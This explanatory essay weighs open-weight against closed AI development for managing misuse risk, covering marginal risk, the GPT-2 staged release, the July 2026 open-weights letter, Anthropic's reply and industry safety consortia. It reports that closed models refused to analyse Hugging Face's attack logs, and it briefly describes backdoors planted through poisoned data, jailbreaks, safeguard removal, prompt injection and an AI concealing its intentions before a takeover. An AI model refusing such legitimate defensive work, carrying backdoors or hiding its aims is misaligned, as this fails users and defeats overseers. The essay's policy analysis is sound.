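# Open-model ecosystems and closed developers: which manages the risks of generative AI better?

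## Open models, closed models and consortia

Generative AI models produce text, images, code and other material on request. Their developers distribute them in two main ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers and let customers send requests to them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others publish models that anyone can download, run and change. Either kind can help someone break into a computer network or prepare a dangerous pathogen, and specialists disagree about which kind makes such misuse easier to find and stop. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit downloadable models, and within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly disagreed with part of their case.

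### Weights, and how much a developer shares

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that hold what it has learned, until its answers improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking its developer, and can alter it by training it further on new examples, a process called fine-tuning.

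An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training code and data private. An open-source model also comes with its training code and training data. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Newspapers and companies often write "open source" when they mean open-weight. Meta's Llama models are the usual example. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them, but withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence.

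The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets slightly less strict requirements for AI. Under its definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not release data it has no right to share.

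Releasing only a model's weights limits safety research. Researchers can test how the model behaves, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that without knowing the training data, they struggle to tell whether the model had already seen the test questions or where a bias came from.

Access to generative AI models ranges from total secrecy to full release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six steps, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Midjourney lets people use version 7 of its image generator only through its own service. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model, and OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5. Users can download Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The BigScience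 project published BLOOM with its data and code as well, under a licence that restricts use. The most open step is a release without such restrictions.

Most of these steps are differences of degree. The move from fine-tuning through an API to downloading the weights is a bigger one, because the developer can no longer cut off access afterwards. Developers can also widen access over time through a staged release, so that problems can emerge before the next step. Restricted access means offering a model only to vetted users or organisations.

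### Two separate questions

Arguments about open and closed AI often confuse whether anyone can download the weights with whether one organisation or many do the work of finding and fixing dangers. All four combinations exist, so public weights don't guarantee many testers, and a company that keeps its weights private isn't necessarily the only one checking its models.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from a single company, Moonshot AI of China. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, is also open-weight, but Z.AI involved outside partners before publishing the weights. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Three of the paper's eight contributors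 work at Z.AI, so this account is partly the developer's description of its own conduct.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed in 2020: only OpenAI ran the model, and it judged each customer's proposed use itself. The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the remaining combination, a consortium whose founders keep their flagship weights private. A consortium here is a group of organisations that pool work on models, safety tools, tests or standards. Under a voluntary agreement that the Forum announced in March 2025, signatories tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyber threats as the main concerns.

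OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta also have seats on its board. Under the membership rules in the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a firm must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. The scale requirement excludes most universities and small firms, so the Forum's members are a handful of very large organisations.

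Their cooperation also has commercial motives. In April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, three of the founders were using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation by Chinese competitors, who train their own models on the outputs of the companies' models. The companies warn that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. US officials estimate that the companies could also lose billions of dollars a year in profit. Five months later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the same three companies were planning a joint standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American securities brokers regulate themselves.

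Open-weight development is less communal than its reputation suggests. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that single companies build the leading families. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. These counts are a poor guide to the number of users because automated systems download the same files repeatedly. Qwen models were the starting point for 69% of the new adaptations published in February 2026. Thousands of people may adapt a model after its release, but they all start from what one company trained. Tse and colleagues warn that an unresolved flaw in a popular base model can spread through everything that others build on it.

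Some companies have ties to both open and closed development. Meta sits on the Forum's board and publishes the open-weight Llama models. OpenAI and Google sell closed models and give away smaller open-weight ones.

### What each arrangement makes possible

Public weights let a university, a regulator or a competitor examine the model itself. Some research on a model's internal workings is impossible through an API. Testers can attack an open-weight model with the same tools that a real attacker would use. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models, after which outsiders can no longer check earlier results. Hospitals and banks can run the model on their own machines and keep sensitive records there, and developers can adapt it to languages that a large company would ignore. Public weights do not guarantee that anybody will examine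 a model, and Bengio and colleagues say only that a wider pool of testers makes finding a harmful flaw more likely.

Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into them.

A closed developer can watch how people use its model, change the safeguards for every customer at once, and withdraw access. OpenAI (2024) told the US government in a submission that it and Microsoft had detected state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The argument is sound, but it covers only the misuse that OpenAI recognised. Kapoor and colleagues raise the harder case of a customer who asks a model to look for flaws in software. Defenders and attackers both do this every day, and their requests may look the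 same to the developer.

Closed development also lets one company decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for everyone who uses its model. Customers who think a refusal is mistaken can only complain or leave, whereas users of an open-weight model can change the model themselves.

### A release that nobody can take back

A developer can publish a closed model later, but cannot recall a model once it is published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think that this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can find a copy elsewhere. In March 2023, Meta's first LLaMA model, which was meant for approved researchers, spread to people Meta had not approved. Licences are weak protection too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes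 although Meta's terms explicitly forbade it.

Open-weight models are hard to repair for the same reason. A host that finds a flaw can fix it for all its customers, while the publisher of open weights can only post a new version and hope that people install it.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer will have fewer ways to respond after release. That seems right, and it is a good reason to wait when there is little evidence. But waiting also keeps the model from people who would have used it in research or defence, so the argument does not settle whether to publish eventually. Private weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand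 the most capable attackers.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an open-weight model can recite a fact about a virus that is also on Wikipedia, a malicious reader gains almost nothing from the model, so the marginal risk is close to zero. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in image models that people fine-tune to make sexual pictures of a particular person. People could already make such pictures with Photoshop, but that took skill, and a fine-tuned model lets people without that skill make them.

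The marginal risk of a release is R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the expected harm with the release and R₀ is the expected harm without it. Most of the disagreement is about R₀. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to name the threat, estimate the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show evidence of what the release adds, consider what new defences could do, and state their assumptions. They found six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. Taken alone, those studies could not establish that the releases added danger, though this did not show that the releases were safe.

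Such judgements also go out of date. In early 2024 the same authors rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By 2026 Z.AI was giving security partners access to GLM-5.3 before everyone else, citing dual-use risks, which are dangers from abilities that serve both attack and defence.

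How risky a new model appears can depend on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes companies comparing a new model with their own previous one, with a competitor's, or with an earlier state of the world. If every developer measures against the latest release, total risk can grow substantially through increases that each look small. Ten releases that each add 5% to the risk before them leave it about 63% higher than at the start. A competitor's closed model can also be a misleading baseline. Even if an open-weight model is no more capable than a closed one already on sale, the comparison is fair only if an attacker could get the same help from the closed model, which depends on how well its safeguards work.

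### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI faced these problems early, and its response changed within two years. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs. The company declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it for misleading news stories, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. It published a much smaller version instead, with 124 million weights, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

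OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August, while four outside institutions studied the full model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model did little more than delay access to it. OpenAI released the full weights in November. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It conceded that it could not know of every threat.

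One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full GPT-2 model shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI judged this increase low, which made it more inclined to release the full model. The increase over the version released in May, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large.

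GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was much more capable, and this time OpenAI offered access only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used the weights. And an API would let the company respond to misuse, which felt "inherently safer" than a release it could not adjust. Only the last reason is about risk, since the other two would have applied to a harmless model. OpenAI began with a private trial, reviewed every application before it went live, and reserved the right to end access for uses such as harassment, spam or deception.

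With GPT-2, OpenAI could withhold the next model size but could not recall the last one it had released. With GPT-3, it could cut off a customer. Outside researchers contributed evidence in 2019, but OpenAI alone decided to publish GPT-2 and, a year later, to keep GPT-3's weights. A comparison of open and closed development has to ask the same four questions of every case: who found the risk, what could anyone do about it, how fast could they do it, and who decided?

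## The open-weights letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July.

Four days after the launch, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had revived efforts within the US government to restrict Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. They had also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked those plans,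 but some of those colleagues had since left. Within the week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was threatening sanctions over alleged distillation, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Moonshot denied the allegation.

The officials were more worried about China than about downloadable weights. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. But most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban on Chinese models would remove much of what American companies and researchers download.

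### Who signed

An open letter to policymakers followed on 24 July. Nvidia's early copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) listed more than 270 companies and organisations, among them Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign. Nearly 200 American startups separately objected to broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

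### The signatories' safety argument

Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories want cheaper AI for small businesses and public institutions, more competition, and customers who do not depend on one supplier. Their safety argument is shorter, and runs roughly like this:

1. Closed models are not safe by default. Intruders can breach them, people can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.
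2. If society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.
3. When the weights are public, many researchers and developers can examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and build safeguards.
4. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect, simulate and answer their attacks.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of the weights after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is still the wrong response, and ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund shared computing power, datasets and evaluation tools.

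Closed models certainly can fail unnoticed, but the point about concentration is weaker because open-weight development is concentrated too. Most new adaptations start from Alibaba's Qwen models.

The argument about attackers and defenders is a good reason to keep access to models that are already public, but a much weaker reason to publish a more powerful one. Once a model is on thousands of computers around the world, criminals will have it whatever American law requires, and a ban would take it away only from companies that obey the law, including those that protect networks. Publishing a model stronger than any now public would give attackers an ability they lacked, and defenders might be able to use that model through a closed service instead.

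Supporters of open weights reply that a closed service may fail defenders when they need it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's view that defenders respond too slowly if they cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced models on their own machines. Nvidia made the point on 27 July, when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group for open security tools. Hugging Face had met this problem that month, when closed models refused to analyse the logs of an attack on its systems because the material looked like hacking. It used an open-weight model instead.

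That example shows a gap, but publishing weights is only one way to fill it. As The Next Web pointed out, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models without sharing the weights. Vetting works for defenders the developer approves, but it is less useful to a small hospital or a company that needs help during an attack.

Defenders who use open-weight models must still pay for computing, engineering and checking, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of the economics of finding software flaws. A cheap model that produces many false alarms can cost more overall than an expensive one, because people have to sort through the alarms. According to the study, open-weight models are likely to be most useful, for now, in parts of the work such as filtering candidate flaws, drafting patches and analysing private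 code that cannot be shared outside the organisation.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he wrote that the company had never advocated banning such models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

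His main worry is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the models' weights are public, since a government could train the most dangerous ones in secret. His second worry is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, acting against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may well add to this second risk, because guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weights models, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them after release.

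Amodei thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help with either danger, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He read the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he rejected both claims. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Both statements could be true even if attackers gained more from a release than defenders did.

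Amodei's best point concerns biology, which the letter does not mention. Defenders can release a software fix within days of finding a flaw. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. If attackers can act so much sooner than defenders, giving both the same model does not make them evenly matched. His worry is about future models, and he gives no evidence that any current open-weight model could help someone make such a weapon.

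Amodei proposes three measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has its own reasons to fear them.

The same tests would affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer could respond to a bad result by adding filters or restricting access, while the developer of an open-weight model would have to make the weights themselves safe or not publish them. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might help make weights safe. Until such methods work well, a strict test that can block releases could keep the strongest open-weight models off the market even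 without a ban.

Amodei also expects too much from testing when he suggests it can show whether open models favour attackers. Before release, testers can remove a model's safeguards to see what an attacker would get, then measure whether it finds software flaws or helps a novice with laboratory work. But they cannot measure how many defenders will later use the model, or how quickly those defenders will fix the flaws it finds.

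### How far weights resemble source code

The signatories' main evidence for safety through openness is the history of open-source software. Much of the internet runs on code that anyone can read, and programmers say that with enough eyes all bugs are shallow. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the comparison holds for language models. It mostly considered fully open-source models, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. This choice favors the comparison, because outsiders have less to inspect when a developer publishes only the weights.

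The comparison partly holds. The scripts that load a model are ordinary code, so reviewers can catch malicious ones, such as those researchers have found on Hugging Face. Anyone who has the weights can check that nobody has swapped the file, whereas customers of a closed model have to trust that the company is serving the model it advertises.

Weights are much harder to interpret than code, though. Programmers write code so that other people can follow it, and a reviewer can usually connect a line to what the program does, but cannot connect particular weights to a model's behaviour in the same way. The training data, even when public, is too large to inspect in depth. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a developer could plant backdoors that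 nobody can detect, even with full access to the model.

Users of open-source software can also compile the published code and check that the result is identical to the program they downloaded. Nobody can practically do this for a frontier model. Retraining costs too much, and small random differences during training would almost certainly produce different weights anyway. Even users of a fully published model must therefore trust the developer's claim that the weights came from the published data.

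The analogy is weakest on repair. A programmer can close most security holes by changing a few lines of code. Developers can try to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model by fine-tuning it, but the results are unreliable, and sometimes fine-tuning only makes the behaviour harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is more dependable, but few developers will do it each time someone finds a flaw, and the retrained model may still produce harmful answers.

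A good fix would still have to reach users. Phones and browsers update automatically, but open-weight models have no established channel for updates. Many run offline, and a new version may break the work of users who have fine-tuned the old one. Users can also weaken safeguards without meaning to. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data had this effect. A company could install a repaired model, train it on its own customer records, and undo part of the repair.

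Flaws in server software and flaws in models also harm different people. A security hole in a web server puts the company running it at risk, so the company has a reason to install the patch. Each patched server leaves attackers with fewer targets. But if a jailbreak makes a model give instructions for a weapon, the victims are people who may never have touched the model. The person who wants the instructions will keep the old version, so updates by honest users don't protect the victims.

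This reasoning does not apply to every flaw. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page to hijack someone's AI assistant. The user is the victim and, like the owner of a web server, has a strong reason to update. Open-weight developers can therefore hope to repair flaws that endanger users more effectively than those that users want to exploit.

Letting more people examine a model's weights can also let more people attack it. According to Zingg and colleagues, attacks that use the weights often work better than attacks through an API, and some that succeed on one model also succeed on unrelated ones. Research on an open-weight model can therefore expose weaknesses in a closed one, which helps the closed model's developer if it learns of them before attackers do.

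Open-source software is poor evidence that finding flaws in a model will lead to repairs. This doesn't make closed models more trustworthy, because their customers must trust the developer about everything an open-weight user can check, as well as everything nobody can check.

### Doubts about the off switch, and a case for waiting

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, challenged the value of being able to withdraw a model. He pointed out that revocation is a term in a company's contract with its customers, so it has no effect on people who use something else. He wrote that "there's no single kill switch to throw," since the leading open-weight developers mostly work beyond Washington's reach and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

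He is right that Anthropic cannot protect anyone from a model it does not run, but he goes too far when he writes that the people Amodei fears were never customers. OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted the operations of state-backed hackers who were using OpenAI's models. How much that achieved depends on what the hackers could use instead, so losing an account will matter less as open-weight models improve.

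Krikorian also argues that the software around a model deserves more attention. One developer can use a model to run a telephone scam and another can use the same model for a nurses' advice line, because the surrounding software determines what the model can access, remember and do. This is a fair description of ordinary products, but it is less reassuring about someone who only wants the model's knowledge of pathogens and needs hardly any software to get it.

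In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes himself as neutral. He suspects that open weights will not be sustainable in the long run, but he would not spend political effort on banning them now. He argues that governments rarely act before a disaster and often overreact after one, so early action is worth fighting for only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He puts a takeover by a superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He does not put hacking there, because he expects governments to restrict open-weight models if criminals use them to do billions of dollars of damage.

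Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening but reaches the same conclusion. The non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia have a median death toll of zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and prompt governments to act. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a large one.

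Another difficulty is that released weights cannot be recalled, as everyone in this dispute accepts. A ban after the first attack would stop later releases, but the model behind the attack would still be on people's computers. Waiting makes sense only if the world can live with the models that are public by then. Alexander puts the lead of closed models over open ones at roughly six months, and Uren cites a similar estimate of four to seven months from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Alexander finds this lead reassuring about an AI takeover. He argues that if the closed models are aligned, they will have six months to warn people and prepare for a dangerous open one. Against misuse by people, the same lead may give useful time for cyber defence, but it is short for developing vaccines.

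He was also unimpressed by Amodei's praise for open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. He wrote that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year and that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic had not said what should happen then.

### Commercial interests

Many of the participants had a lot of money at stake, and Axios observed that a company's source of income helps to predict its position. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, so more models mean more customers. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) added that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large buyers of Nvidia chips, are trying to rely less on those chips, which makes the users of open models more valuable to Nvidia. Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, also signed. Its president, Michele Catasta, told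 Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome.

Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to closed models, and in July both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Krikorian reports Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. If customers can get adequate work from open models at a fraction of the price, the closed developers will have to charge less or lose them. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals.

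OpenAI's position is less clear. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter, but The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Publicly, OpenAI said that progress in Chinese models was no argument against openness and that the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models. Signing committed OpenAI to little because the letter does not specify which restrictions would be premature.

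The campaign seems to have worked, at least for a time. After the outcry, the administration set aside sanctions and trade bans and turned to making American models more competitive, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In early August, the White House completed a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The framework expressly does not restrict open models after release, but it left the treatment of Chinese open models unresolved, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

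These interests are a reason to distrust confident statements from either side, but we cannot infer from them who is right. Nvidia would want to sell chips whether or not open models help defenders, and Anthropic would prefer fewer cheap competitors whether or not biology favours attackers.

### Claims that cases can test

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much control a customer should have over a model. Other parts are factual:

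- Outsiders who have the weights find dangerous flaws that the developer missed, and their findings lead to repairs that people install. A long list of discovered flaws would support only the first half of this.
- Defenders need open weights because they cannot get equivalent help from closed models in time. Refused requests and slow vetting would count in favour, and quick access to a suitable closed model would count against.
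- People soon remove the safeguards from a strong open-weight model, and the altered version gives attackers help they could not get elsewhere. Uren cites research from May 2026 in which removal was quick and easy, but the second half requires a comparison with other available models and tools.
- Closed developers notice serious misuse and stop it before it does harm. Their own reports can show successes, but they leave out whatever the developers failed to notice.
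- Tests before release reveal the dangers that matter afterwards. The best evidence would be a model whose later misuse, or lack of it, someone could compare with what the testers predicted.

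## The AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance

The signatories of the July letter expect many researchers and developers to find flaws that one company would miss. Several consortia have tried to organise that work. The earliest, BigScience, trained and published a large general-purpose model. The later ones have mostly shared tools, tests and advice, and left each member to decide what to release.

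### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was a research project that Hugging Face coordinated from 2021 to 2022. More than a thousand researchers, many of them volunteers, trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. The model has 176 billion weights and can write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Working groups debated the training data, tests and licence, which a company would normally settle in private.

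The licence forbids uses such as spreading false information to harm people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on a modified version must include the same restrictions. Users are also asked to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But a licence only works if someone notices a breach and acts on it, and BigScience was a temporary project whose members went back to their own jobs. They could not see what people did with the downloaded files. BLOOM was a weak model by the standards of 2026, so its release did little to test whether such a licence could contain a dangerous one.

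### What the AI Alliance produced

IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 with around 50 other members, including CERN, the Linux Foundation and more than a dozen universities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not join. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that members would start projects and run them independently, and others could join as they saw fit. The group had not yet agreed on what "open" meant.

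A year later the AI Alliance had more than 140 member organisations in 23 countries. Its safety and trust working group had more than 230 participants from over 40 organisations, including some outside the alliance. The group compiled a guide to safety tools, began classifying what developers should test for, and released an early version of software for running the tests.

They also built Safety BAT, a website that compares safety benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a developer can save money by running only one. This is useful, but two benchmarks can agree perfectly and both fail to predict whether a model will cause harm.

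Many of the best-known tools in the guide came from individual companies. Meta's Llama Guard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' prompts and the main model's answers so that an application can block whatever the classifier marks as harmful. Nvidia's Garak is a scanner that sends a model many kinds of hostile prompts and records whether the model leaks data or can be jailbroken, which means prompted in a way that gets past its safeguards. The working group deserves credit for collecting and explaining such tools, but their makers would probably have published them anyway.

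Spisak, Greco and colleagues, who worked for Meta, IBM and other members, surveyed the Alliance's member organisations about safety practice in 2024. The survey targeted about 100 members and drew 110 responses, roughly half from established companies. On average, respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10. Legal worries were the main reason, ahead of regulation and customer satisfaction. Two-thirds had seen no use of AI that was too risky to deploy. Respondents' most common complaint was that they did not trust the existing safety benchmarks, and they wanted better benchmarks more than automated attack tests or better guardrails.

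The complaint about benchmarks is the most valuable result, because it came from people who had to choose tests for real products. The two-thirds figure is less reassuring than it looks, because respondents mainly ran chatbots, coding assistants and summarisers, and were judging uses that a company might choose for itself. The danger from public weights comes largely from people outside these companies, whose plans a survey of members would not reveal. The respondents' most popular models were OpenAI's GPT series and Llama, so the answers come from companies that build on both closed and open-weight models.

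The Alliance also lobbied governments. It opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. It also objected to laws that place "undue responsibility" on a model's developer for the risks of applications that other people build. This objection is fair for ordinary applications, because a hospital that connects a model to patient records knows more about the dangers than the company that trained the model. It is less convincing when a model can give hazardous help directly to anyone who downloads it.

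In late 2024 the Alliance announced that it would expand its reach tenfold during 2025. By 2026 it consisted of two non-profits, one for research and education and the other an industry association that also does advocacy. Its home page describes the mission, members and forthcoming events, but not how many developers use the tests or what flaws the tests have exposed. Without that information, it is hard to credit the Alliance with making any particular model safer.

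Meta has become less committed to publishing its best work. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its strongest model at the time, without releasing the weights. Membership of the AI Alliance left Meta free to publish or withhold them.

### Nvidia's alliance and its absentees

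Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, three days after the letter, to develop free tools for securing AI systems and for using AI in cyber defence. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) listed 37 founding organisations, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. Eight days later there were more than 120. The longer list effectively includes some companies twice, since Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat.

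StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing at the launch. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that they were still absent in October, as was Meta. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* attributed Anthropic's absence to Amodei's fear that people would turn open-weight models into weapons. OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, but supporting its general case evidently did not commit them to joining the alliance that grew out of it.

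The leading Chinese developers are missing too. The partners named in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* include publishers of open weights such as Mistral and Nous Research, but not Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI. The alliance's favourite example is Hugging Face's response to an intrusion in July, for which Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Without these companies, the alliance can test their models after publication but has no obvious way to influence them beforehand.

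### What the tools do

Several of the contributed tools solve problems for a company that runs AI on its own systems. Safetensors, which Hugging Face created, is a file format for storing weights. Some older formats can carry program code that runs when someone opens the file, so an attacker can hide malware in what looks like a model. A Safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so loading it cannot start a program. The format doesn't affect what the model has learned, so the file can still hold a model that has a backdoor or readily helps hackers.

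Other tools limit what agents can do. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Nvidia's OpenShell confines an agent to particular files, tools and actions. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing such limits, such as which customer records an agent may open. Ordinary software outside the model checks each action against the rules, so they still apply if a web page tricks the model into trying something forbidden.

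Microsoft's MDASH uses several agents to look for security holes in software. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) describes how these agents find a possible flaw, evaluate it and then demonstrate that an attacker could exploit it. The last step helps rule out false alarms, which waste much of defenders' time, but it also produces a working attack that a malicious user of the tool could carry out.

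All of these help people who want to be protected. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install Cedar, or will write rules that allow everything. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 made this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, saying that once a model runs on a disconnected machine, its safety controls are just another layer of software that the user can alter or remove. The objection applies equally to Shieldstral, a safety classifier that Mistral released as open weights in August.

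Nvidia answers, much as Krikorian did, that safety depends on the whole system around a model, but that system offers no protection when an attacker is running it.

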